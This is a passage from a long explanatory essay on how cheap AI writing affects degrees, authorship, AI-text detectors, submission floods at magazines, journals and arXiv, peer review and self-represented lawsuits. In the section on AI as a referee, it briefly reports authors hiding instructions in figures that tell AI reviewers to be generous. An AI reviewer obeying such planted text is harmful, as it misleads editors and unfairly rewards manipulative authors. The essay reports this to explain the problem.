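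A degree from a university that admits only strong applicants is also some evidence of ability, even if the graduate learned little there. But that may not be enough to justify the degree's price, because an employer who cares only about selection could ask for the admission test score and ignore the four years that followed. Admission also relies partly on application essays, which have the same weakness as cover letters. Dartmouth, Yale, Brown and Harvard all brought back test requirements in 2024, mainly because of evidence that scores predict how students will do, and the requirements now also protect them from essays written by AI.

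Employers may still value degrees partly because reputations change slowly. They judge a university by the graduates they have already hired, most of whom studied before ChatGPT. Students who started a four-year course in autumn 2022 had ChatGPT from their first term and graduated in 2026, so employers have only begun to find out what they can do. If those graduates know less, the reputation of their degrees will probably fall slowly, and it may take as long to recover.

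Employers already seem to be asking for higher grades. On Handshake, a job site for students, the share of employers requiring a grade average of at least 3.5 out of 4 rose from about 9% in 2020 to nearly 25% in 2026, according to a press release carried by WBOC, a local American broadcaster. The source is weak, but raising the cutoff would make sense for an employer who receives too many applications with good grades. A higher cutoff works only while enough students fall below it, and it gives students another reason to choose courses where AI can do most of the work.

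## What does a name on a work mean, and can anyone check it?

A degree reflects the judgement of dozens of teachers, but most books and articles come with only a name, and readers have to decide what to infer from it.

Readers usually infer several things from a name on a work. A byline gives credit, which can help a researcher get a job or a novelist sell the next book. It assigns responsibility, so a particular person has to correct the mistakes and may be sued over them. It also identifies whose judgement the work reflects, which is why a restaurant review is more useful to someone who has agreed with the critic before. When one person thought of, wrote and checked a text, nobody had to ask which of these mattered.

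### Ghostwriters, paid and free

Ghostwriting separated these functions long before AI. A politician who signs a memoir drafted by a journalist takes the credit and the responsibility. Most readers don't mind much, because they bought the book for the politician's memories and opinions, which the journalist got by interviewing the politician.

Ghostwriting misleads readers when the hidden writer also supplies the judgement. Court documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to draft 26 medical papers favourable to hormone therapy, which academic doctors then signed. Physicians who read the papers thought they were getting a professor's independent view.

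This problem stayed small because ghostwriters are expensive. One may charge tens of thousands of dollars for a book, so readers could safely assume that a gardening column came from the gardener named on it. Now anyone can get the same help with any text for almost nothing, so readers have less reason to assume this, even about people who still write every word. A human ghostwriter can also refuse to write something false, or tell others about it later. Wyeth's arrangement left a paper trail because two companies had to exchange drafts and invoices. A chatbot leaves at most a log, which usually only the user and the AI company can see.

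Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, confronted the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television for using AI while writing his autobiography, and concluded that he had not written it himself. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that the author is the person who can answer for a text. On this view, AI does harm only when it weakens the writer's ability to understand the work, judge it and change its direction.

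An autobiography is an easy case for Bjerre, since nobody is better placed than Thorborg to say whether the book gets his life right. A guide to edible mushrooms is harder, because someone who generates one and signs it has accepted responsibility for it but may not know whether its advice is safe. A buyer comparing two such guides can't tell which author could defend the contents.

### Who proved the theorem?

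Mathematicians have had to face these questions sooner than most, because in 2026 AI began to solve problems they had been stuck on for decades. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Its post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then got in touch to say that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

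He has a point, since the people who built the model probably contributed more than whoever typed the prompt. But the same reasoning applies to the mathematicians outside OpenAI whose papers the model learned from.

Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a result himself. On 20 November, he posted a four-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on his personal website. He said he had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

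A company that signs a paper can correct a mistake and will still exist in ten years, but readers can't tell from its name which mathematician to ask about a puzzling step. Alpöge's name gives readers someone to question, but it doesn't show how much of the idea was his. Readers would know more about where an argument came from if the model's name were on the paper, but a model can't retract a paper, so in practice the company behind it would have to.

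Responsibility for correctness matters less here than in most fields, because software can check a formal proof. Alpöge's proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, so no reader has to trust him on the individual steps. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a much shorter job than reading the proof. The Lean check doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

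### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June by a working group of 16 researchers, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. Under the declaration, human authors are responsible for their arguments and citations, however they produced them. They should include a section on the tools they used. Because models often fail to cite the work they draw on, authors should also look for those sources and say so when they can't find them. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and an early list of signatories had 2,616 names.

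Some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof may deserve to be its author. Michael Harris, one of the drafters, answers in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that human authorship is a political position and doesn't follow from an abstract concept of the author. This is a candid defence and probably the right one. Logic doesn't prevent a journal from listing "Claude" as an author, so the case for human authorship has to rest on what would happen to mathematics if journals did.

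Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks the drafters put individual credit ahead of progress. If models trained on everyone's papers discover truths faster, then losing credit may just come with that progress. A theorem is just as true without an author, but universities use credit to decide whom to hire. If papers stop showing what a person can do, hiring committees will need another way to judge candidates.

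Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would keep the paper but change how committees give credit for it. They would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and credit what remains, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. But the remainder shrinks with every new model, so a proof that earned credit in January might not earn it in June. Committees would also have to decide how many attempts and hints the model gets, as patent examiners would if they used AI to test obviousness.

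*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes relying less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. That measures understanding directly, but it has the same drawbacks as oral exams for students.

### What journals ask authors to admit

Research journals mostly agree that AI can't be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most publishers follow, reasons that a tool can't take responsibility for the work it helps to produce. The medical editors' committee whose recommendations many health journals use takes the same position.

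Publishers differ on disclosure. *Science* banned AI-written text in January 2023, but lifted the ban within the year and now asks authors to describe how they used AI, including their prompts. *Nature* asks authors to document their use of a language model but exempts copy-editing. Elsevier, the largest publisher, asks for a declaration but exempts basic grammar and spelling checks. An author who has AI rewrite every paragraph for clarity might therefore have to disclose this to one journal but not another, and it isn't clear when polishing becomes writing.

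Few authors disclose that they used AI writing tools. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or 0.1%, that did, although 70% of journals had AI policies. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of AI use disclosed it. In a larger set of over a million papers, suspected AI text was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one, according to The Scientist.

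Not all of these authors broke a rule, since most of the journals allowed some uses of AI. The researchers admit that their method can't distinguish language polishing from wholesale generation. Papers by authors from non-English-speaking countries contained more suspected AI text, much of which may be translation or correction. Still, a disclosure rule that changes so little hardly works. Authors who disclose AI use risk readers' contempt, though they would risk almost nothing by staying silent.

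Mathematics has moved further toward disclosing AI use. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share was 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise must come from more mathematicians using AI, so it doesn't prove that they have become more open about it. But the stigma of using AI is presumably weaker in a field where machines produced the year's most admired results.

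Peer pressure may also help. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new preprint in two subfields during one week in September for an AI statement, and set out to write politely to authors about their duty to report their methods.

A disclosure of AI use has to be specific to be useful. Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals should require detailed disclosure, and he includes one in the essay. He used a model to find examples and legal precedents, compile the bibliography and supply words he could define but not recall, and he wrote all the prose himself. Readers therefore know which sentences to check for invented sources, which they could not learn from "AI assisted in the preparation of this work".

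### Labels on books

Book buyers get less information than journal readers. Since 2023 Amazon has required people who use its self-publishing service to tell the company when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited it heavily afterwards. They needn't mention AI they used only to edit or check their own writing. When Amazon introduced the rule, it didn't show shoppers the answers.

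Some writers would rather label the human books. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark that members can put on a book after attesting that a person wrote the text. Minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking, don't disqualify a book. The mark could earn human authors the premium that Burk expects for handmade work, but it rests on their word, as does an application to register a copyright under the human authorship rule. Someone who generated a book with AI can put the logo on its cover just as easily. People who misuse the mark risk losing it or facing a trademark suit, but that deters them only to the extent that they are likely to be caught.

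Judges of literary prizes have the same problem. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* discusses prizes that went to apparently AI-generated stories. That attribution is uncertain, because readers often accuse writers of using AI on style alone. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, argues that critics have mistaken features of postcolonial melodrama for signs of AI, and that this reflects a cultural bias. Judges who don't know a literary tradition may therefore mistake its florid style for a chatbot's.

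### How a detector decides

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a person or a model produced a text. Early versions measured how predictable each word was, since language models tend to choose likely ones. This penalised people who write with a small vocabulary. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors learn the difference from large collections of human and AI text.

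Either way, the software gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-made if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text, so the right threshold depends on which mistake does more damage.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, University of Chicago, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older free one. The study collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching versions. Pangram, the best detector, wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human texts in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI texts. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, were somewhat worse. The free detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending on the genre.

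These headline results slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the study tuned each detector's threshold for each genre on the same texts used to test it. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and a teacher or editor has no way to tune it like that. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones. Originality.ai also flagged few human passages, but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Even zero false flags in 1,992 human texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%, or 150 wrong flags in 100,000 human-written essays. The study also gives no separate results for non-native writers, for whom earlier detectors performed worst.

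Jabarian and Imas then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

The detectors did worse in later tests. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried newer versions of the same three products on human writing, on AI text from a short prompt, and on AI text that imitated a particular author. The detectors caught nearly all the text from short prompts, but they missed up to one in five of the imitations overall and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, so some of the missed texts did raise suspicion.

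A journalist at Indicator looked for a weakness in Pangram to exploit. In a set of 588 texts built around that weakness, Pangram classified 86% of the AI writing as human. A determined cheat might get similar results, but the figure doesn't measure how often Pangram misses ordinary AI writing. Swapping a few words in a short passage could also reverse its verdict. The journalist was fairly impressed by Pangram's resilience, but worried that people treat a detector's result as conclusive when it should be one part of an investigation.

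### How often is a flag wrong?

The share of a detector's accusations that are wrong depends on how many of the texts it checks are AI-made, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can be wrong in far more than 1% of its accusations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text, wrongly flags 1% of human text, and checks 10,000 texts. If 100 of them are AI-made, it flags 90 AI texts and 99 human ones, so about 52% of its accusations are wrong. If 5,000 are AI-made, it flags 4,500 AI texts and 50 human ones, so about 1% are wrong.

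| | If 10% are AI-made | If 1% are AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written texts | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 52% |

The detector performs identically in both columns. In the second there are so many human writers that 1% of them outnumber the AI users it catches. If *p* is the share of AI-made texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

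(1 − *p*) × *f* / [(1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *d*]

Lowering *f* to 0.1% would reduce the share of wrong flags in the second column to about 10%. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution first decide how many false alarms it will tolerate, then adjust the threshold to stay under that limit, and then compare how much the detectors miss.

As more people use AI, *p* rises and a flag is more likely to be right. But a correct flag may be weaker evidence that someone broke a rule, because more of the flagged texts will be drafts that a person wrote and a model tidied up, which only some rules forbid.

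### Accused on a detector's word

In 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism. The university had calculated that a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

If each essay has a 1% risk of a false flag, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree, all without AI, has about a one in three chance of at least one. But the risk is probably uneven, with most students never flagged and a few with an unusual style flagged several times. A dean may then take a second flag as confirmation of the first, even though both flags come from the same mistake.

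The few court rulings so far have depended on what evidence the school had besides a flag from AI-detection software. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student sued over his punishment for using AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the teacher also checked the document's revision history, which showed about 52 minutes of work, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The text also cited books that don't exist. A federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade.

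Adelphi University, in New York, had a weaker case against Orion Newby, a first-year student who denied using AI on an essay that Turnitin had flagged. He sued, and a state judge found that the university had no valid basis for its decision and ordered it to clear his record.

A revision history is much better evidence than a score, because it relates to how the student worked and gives an innocent student something to point to. But it also burdens honest writers, who now have a reason to write in software that records every keystroke, and it doesn't help a student who drafts on paper. It isn't hard to fake either, since a student can buy a program that types a finished essay into a document at human speed, with pauses and corrections.

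## How do journals and publishers choose when submissions are nearly free?

An editor can reject any story without proving that a chatbot wrote it, whereas a university has to defend its accusations. But someone still has to open each file, and in February 2023 Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, was getting too many. He stopped taking submissions around noon on 20 February. The magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

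Fast Company Middle East (2023) reported that Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month from the magazine for submitting plagiarised or machine-written work before October 2022, and almost 120 in January 2023. In February he had banned more than 500 by the 21st.

*Clarkesworld* pays 12 cents a word, so a 4,000-word story earns $480. A submitter who thinks the chance of acceptance is 1 in 100 would expect to earn $4.80 per attempt on average. If the story takes forty hours to write, that is 12 cents an hour, and hardly anyone who cares only about the money will bother. If a chatbot writes it in ten minutes, the same $4.80 works out at almost $29 an hour. The real chance for such a story was probably close to zero, but many of the submitters may not have known that. In a post quoted by Willison (2023), Clarke said the flood of submissions was worst at well-known magazines that are always open,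 and blamed websites promoting "write for money" schemes.

The forty hours had deterred people who didn't care about the story, but not bad writers. Clarke's staff had always read plenty of dull stories by sincere authors.

Clarke rejected detectors as unreliable, submission fees because they would lose too many legitimate authors, and paper manuscripts as impractical, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). He told MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam temporary stops accepting submissions* (2023) that he would change the submission software, reopen, and probably have to close again. The magazine reopened within weeks and has since relied on its own screening to set suspicious stories apart. There seem to be no published figures on how many human writers the screening flags by mistake.

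### Forty thousand papers a month

Academic journals rarely pay authors, but a publication can help a researcher get a job, so researchers have a similar incentive to submit. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT, according to a 2026 article in the journal by Gartenberg and colleagues, cited in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026). A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise ChatGPT caused. Evidence in the journal article suggests that editors rejected much of the extra work because it contributed little, rather than because it contained errors.

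The best monthly counts come from arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions but don't referee them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

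Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a written limit, which it calls a stopgap. Each submitter may send up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have already spent time on them. According to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv complained of "thin" papers and of "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several.

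Submissions rose despite the limit, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the limit, since the total might have been higher without it. The limit affects only people who would have sent three or more papers, so it can't stop growth from many people sending one or two. It also applies only to the submitter, so a large team can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

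Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' time rather than to how much science people are doing. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have five genuine results in a month. This is a real drawback, and arXiv has more or less conceded this by calling the rule temporary. But until someone finds a faster way to moderate, lifting the limit would mean a longer queue for everyone, including people who post one paper a year.

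Other screens are narrower. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). On arXiv, authors now risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). That rule doesn't stop careful authors from submitting papers that are just as empty but cite real work.

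### When reviewers like good writing

A paper that gets past the moderators or editors may go to expert reviewers, and Bichler and Gopal model what happens there. In their model, each author divides effort between substance, *x*, which is the work that determines what the paper establishes, and polish, *y*, which is how well it presents that work. The author's career gains *A* for each unit of substance and *B* for each unit of polish. The effort costs

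(*χx*² + 2*ρxy* + *κy*²) / 2*θ*

where *χ* is the cost of substance, *κ* is the cost of polish and *θ* is the author's ability. The middle term, with *ρ*, reflects that time spent on one makes the other harder to fit in. The author who weighs gains against costs chooses

*x* = *θ*(*κA* − *ρB*) / (*χκ* − *ρ*²)

A higher reward for polish therefore reduces substance, because it draws time away.

Bichler and Gopal then compare two places to publish. A platform uses software to check papers for technical errors and does nothing else. A journal runs the same checks and adds human reviewers, who endorse the papers they think matter. Suppose an endorsement raises the reward for substance by some amount and the reward for polish by *t* times that amount. The journal gets more substance out of authors than the platform only if

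*t* < *κ*/*ρ*

When polish becomes easier to produce, *κ* falls, and so does the weight reviewers can safely give polish. In one example, an author has *θ* = 1, *χ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.1, and the platform has *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.2. Reviewers add 1 to the reward for substance and 0.5 to the reward for polish, so *t* = 0.5.

| Cost of polish (*κ*) | Highest safe weight on polish (*κ*/*ρ*) | Substance on the platform | Substance at the journal |
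| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Reviewers lead authors to do nearly twice as much substantive work when polish is hard to produce, but only half as much when it is easy. Reviewers judge papers the same way in both cases, but authors gain more from supplying polish once it becomes easy.

These made-up values exaggerate the effect. In Bichler and Gopal's own example of a reversal, the journal goes from 6% more substance than the platform to 2% less, and this requires polish to be hundreds of times cheaper to produce than substance. In their main illustration, the journal never becomes harmful.

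The result also depends on polish still taking time. If a researcher can get a well-written paper at the press of a button, *ρ* is zero and polish no longer competes with the research, as Bichler and Gopal acknowledge. AI also makes coding and data work take less effort, which in the model raises substance. The harmful case therefore applies to authors who still spend time on repeated redrafts because reviewers reward them, and nobody seems to have measured how common such authors are.

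In the model, if able authors produce both more polish and more substance, polish remains a clue to substance. Reviewers who predict substance as well as they can may then give polish more weight as it becomes easier to produce. They ignore it if every paper is equally polished, and count it against a paper once worthless submissions are common enough and more polished than good ones.

Bichler and Gopal suggest that journals commit in advance to ignoring polish. Reviewers could be required to assess the contribution, its importance and the evidence before making a recommendation. Ignoring polish makes their judgments slightly less accurate, since it is sometimes a useful clue, but the loss is small when they read carefully. It would also help researchers who write awkward English and can't afford an editor.

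Reviewers seem to reward presentation. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 7,404 submissions for 2024 and 19,814 for 2026. Its reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Bichler and Gopal used about 150,000 reviews to compare reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, an extra point for presentation was associated with an increase in the overall rating about 40% as large as the increase for an extra point for contribution. But each reviewer gives all the scores, so one who likes a paper may raise them all, and clear writing can also make good evidence easier to see. Bichler and Gopal acknowledge that the data don't test the model.

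### How a journal could lose its good authors at once

In the second half of the model, which covers who submits, Bichler and Gopal distinguish two kinds of junk papers. Flawed papers contain errors or invented results, and software can catch some of them. Marginal papers are correct but unimportant, so they pass every technical check and take up reviewers' time.

Reviewers sometimes endorse junk of either kind. Readers can't tell which endorsed papers are junk, so they value the journal's endorsement in proportion to the share of its papers that are good. If 80 of 100 published papers are good, acceptance is worth 80% of what it would be at a journal that published only good papers.

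More junk lowers the share of good papers and lengthens the wait for a decision. Some good authors then decide the journal is no longer worth the trouble and publish elsewhere. This lowers the share of good papers again, which drives out more of them. As junk increases, the process at first settles at a new level with fewer good authors, but past a certain point it no longer settles.

In the paper's numerical example, rescaled to 100 researchers who could each submit a good paper, the decline goes like this:

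| Junk papers reaching reviewers | Good papers submitted | Share of endorsed papers that are good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 97 | 91% |
| 40 | 73 | 65% |
| 68 | about 29 | about 30% |
| Slightly more | 0 | 0% |

At the step after the first three rows, all the remaining good authors leave, though an editor might have expected to lose only a few more. Removing the extra junk doesn't bring them back, because nobody wants to be the first good author in a journal full of junk. The editor may not see much warning in the published papers either. The weakest of the good authors leave first, so the average ability of those who remain rises while the total amount of good work falls.

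The example makes the harsh assumption that reviewers accept junk as readily as good work. If they never endorsed junk, reviews would get slower but the sudden collapse could not happen. The model also assumes that reviewers have a fixed number of hours, that authors have only one alternative to the journal, and that junk comes from people who produce nothing else. In reality a decent researcher may write three marginal papers on the side, and an author who leaves one good journal can go to another. Bichler and Gopal don't claim that collapse is inevitable. In one of their examples, junk increases and then levels off, and the journal survives. They name no journal that has collapsed in this way.

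### The agents' papers

Marginal papers matter most in the model because software can't remove them, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests that AI can produce many of them. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Ahmad and colleagues report that 35 human-run laboratories let 936 AI agents work for twelve weeks. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track.

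According to Bichler and Gopal's summary, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers in blinded comparisons on experimental rigour and on how well measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) adds that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts. Editors therefore can't rely on sloppy methods to identify unimportant papers. The weakness in novelty may not last, given what AI has done in mathematics this year.

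The agents also founded a journal, whose referees saw only the text of each draft. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. If half the drafts a journal receives are flawed, a flag from such referees raises the chance that a draft is flawed from 50% to about 52%. Sixteen drafts are too few to rule out that the referees had some skill, though they could hardly have had much.

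A natural remedy is to give referees the code and data as well as the text. The agents' preprint server already traced every reported number to an output file, and a program can check such links without subject expertise. Most reviewers of human papers still work mainly from the text, and many don't have time to run the code.

### AI as a referee

AI could save reviewers time, and there is some evidence that it helps. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments on papers in *Nature* journals overlapped with a human reviewer's about 31% of the time, compared with about 29% for two human reviewers. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, AI sent private comments to reviewers whose reviews were vague or unprofessional. About 27% of those who got comments revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.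 The trial is the most encouraging result, probably because people still made the judgements.

AI does worse when it makes the recommendation itself. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers differed by a factor of six between models, so a paper's acceptance could depend on which model the journal used. Human reviewers also disagree a lot, but a journal that relies on one model would apply that model's quirks to every paper. The model may also share blind spots with the one that drafted the paper, as Catalini and colleagues warned.

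Authors can also manipulate an AI referee in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Some have put hidden instructions in published figures telling AI reviewers to be generous. A journal can search for known tricks, but authors will look for new ones.

Banning AI from reviewing is hard to enforce, since a reviewer can paste a manuscript into a chatbot at home. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, Xuegong Zhang argued in *Nature* in August 2026 that bans are impossible to monitor and that journals should offer structured AI help while keeping reviewers accountable. Bichler and Gopal would divide the work similarly, with software checking validity and people deciding what matters. They would leave significance to people because a scholarly community can argue about its criteria and hold an editor responsible for a decision, not because they assume people are better at judging it.

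Software checks don't make up for bad reviewing, however. In the model, removing flawed papers makes a journal's endorsement more valuable, so authors put more effort into whatever its reviewers reward, whether that is substance or, if the reviewers overvalue it, polish.

None of this produces more reviewers. MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents run by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, lets agents publish only if they earn credits by writing adequate reviews of other papers. Human journals could copy the rule, but authors could have a chatbot write the reviews too, and the credits would then take almost no effort to earn.

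## What happens to courts and public agencies when filing is easy?

When *Clarkesworld* had too many stories, Neil Clarke stopped taking them for a few weeks, but courts can't stop taking cases. Anyone who pays the fee for a federal lawsuit, or persuades the court that they can't afford it, can expect a judge to deal with the case. Americans have had a statutory right to sue without a lawyer since 1789. Courts also can't hire more judges when they get busy, because only Congress can add federal judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990.

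The filing fee, now $405, helped keep the number of federal lawsuits manageable. For people suing without a lawyer, the bigger obstacle was writing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. It has to explain why a federal court may hear the case and give enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can draft one in minutes.

### Sue, hire a lawyer or drop it

In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model a person with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time. A person alone wins 20% of the time and has to do drafting work she would pay $2,000 to avoid. She drops a $5,000 claim, because a 20% chance of winning it is worth only $1,000. In this example, people sue alone over claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000 and hire a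 lawyer for larger ones.

If AI cuts the drafting cost to $200, people sue without a lawyer over anything worth between $1,000 and $24,500. Some of those newly suing without a lawyer would otherwise not have sued, and others would have hired one. Weaker claims also become worth drafting, since a $10,000 claim needs only a 2% chance of success, down from 20%.

### A jump after twenty flat years

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) looked for this effect in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. About 11% of cases involved a self-represented party for almost two decades, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran Pangram, the AI detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's tests, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019.

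| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | not yet known | not yet known | 18.0% |

The number of cases with lawyers on both sides changed little, so most of the new litigants without lawyers probably would not otherwise have sued. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where many people already went to court without a lawyer. In patent and product liability cases, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence, the self-represented share hardly changed.

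Vermont had the most extreme growth, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the federal immigration agency to decide an application it had left waiting. People had shared instructions on online forums. One writer had asked Microsoft's free chatbot for a draft, then paid a lawyer on a freelance site $150 to polish it. The grievances were genuine. Without Vermont, the national share would have been at most half a percentage point lower.

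### Could something else explain it?

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare with, only earlier years.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is hardship, since American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and people who are behind on their bills can't afford lawyers. But those people are mostly defendants, as the paper notes, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The other is that federal agencies stopped enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left individuals to sue for themselves. That may well explain some of the 2025 jump, but it can't explain the rise in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change of administration.

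Zhang and two colleagues at micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, tried to supply the missing comparison group. They used prisoners, who also often sue without a lawyer, but few of whom can use a chatbot. By 2025, self-representation had grown 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier upward trend. This makes it unlikely that the growth came from courts becoming friendlier to people without lawyers. The comparison is weaker at ruling out economic causes, because a rise in credit card debt could bring more people outside prison to court without affecting prisoners. AI is probably a large part of the explanation, but nobody can yet say how large.

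Georgetown Law also objects that nobody had tested Pangram on legal writing. Shah and Levy did so in part when they ran it on their 800 complaints from before 2023, and it flagged only one. That is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary of the November 2026 paper *Detection Objection*, reports that one detector classed between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, as AI-written, depending on how the researchers set it. Legal writing is hard for detectors to classify because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages.

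To calibrate its method on court papers that had certainly involved AI, the Stanford team used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had caught citations to cases that don't exist, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The team then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara this share, excluding debt collection cases, rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, and that San Francisco's share is similar. Focal News puts the share at 72% for self-represented litigants in Santa Clara, up from 19% in 2024, and at about a third for lawyers.

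People who file invented cases are almost always careless, so a method tuned on their filings probably misses users who edit thoroughly. The Stanford team calls its estimates conservative.

### More paper in each case

Shah and Levy found little sign that easier filing brought in weaker cases, as they had expected it would. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. These categories are crude, since a settlement may be worth $500 or $50,000.

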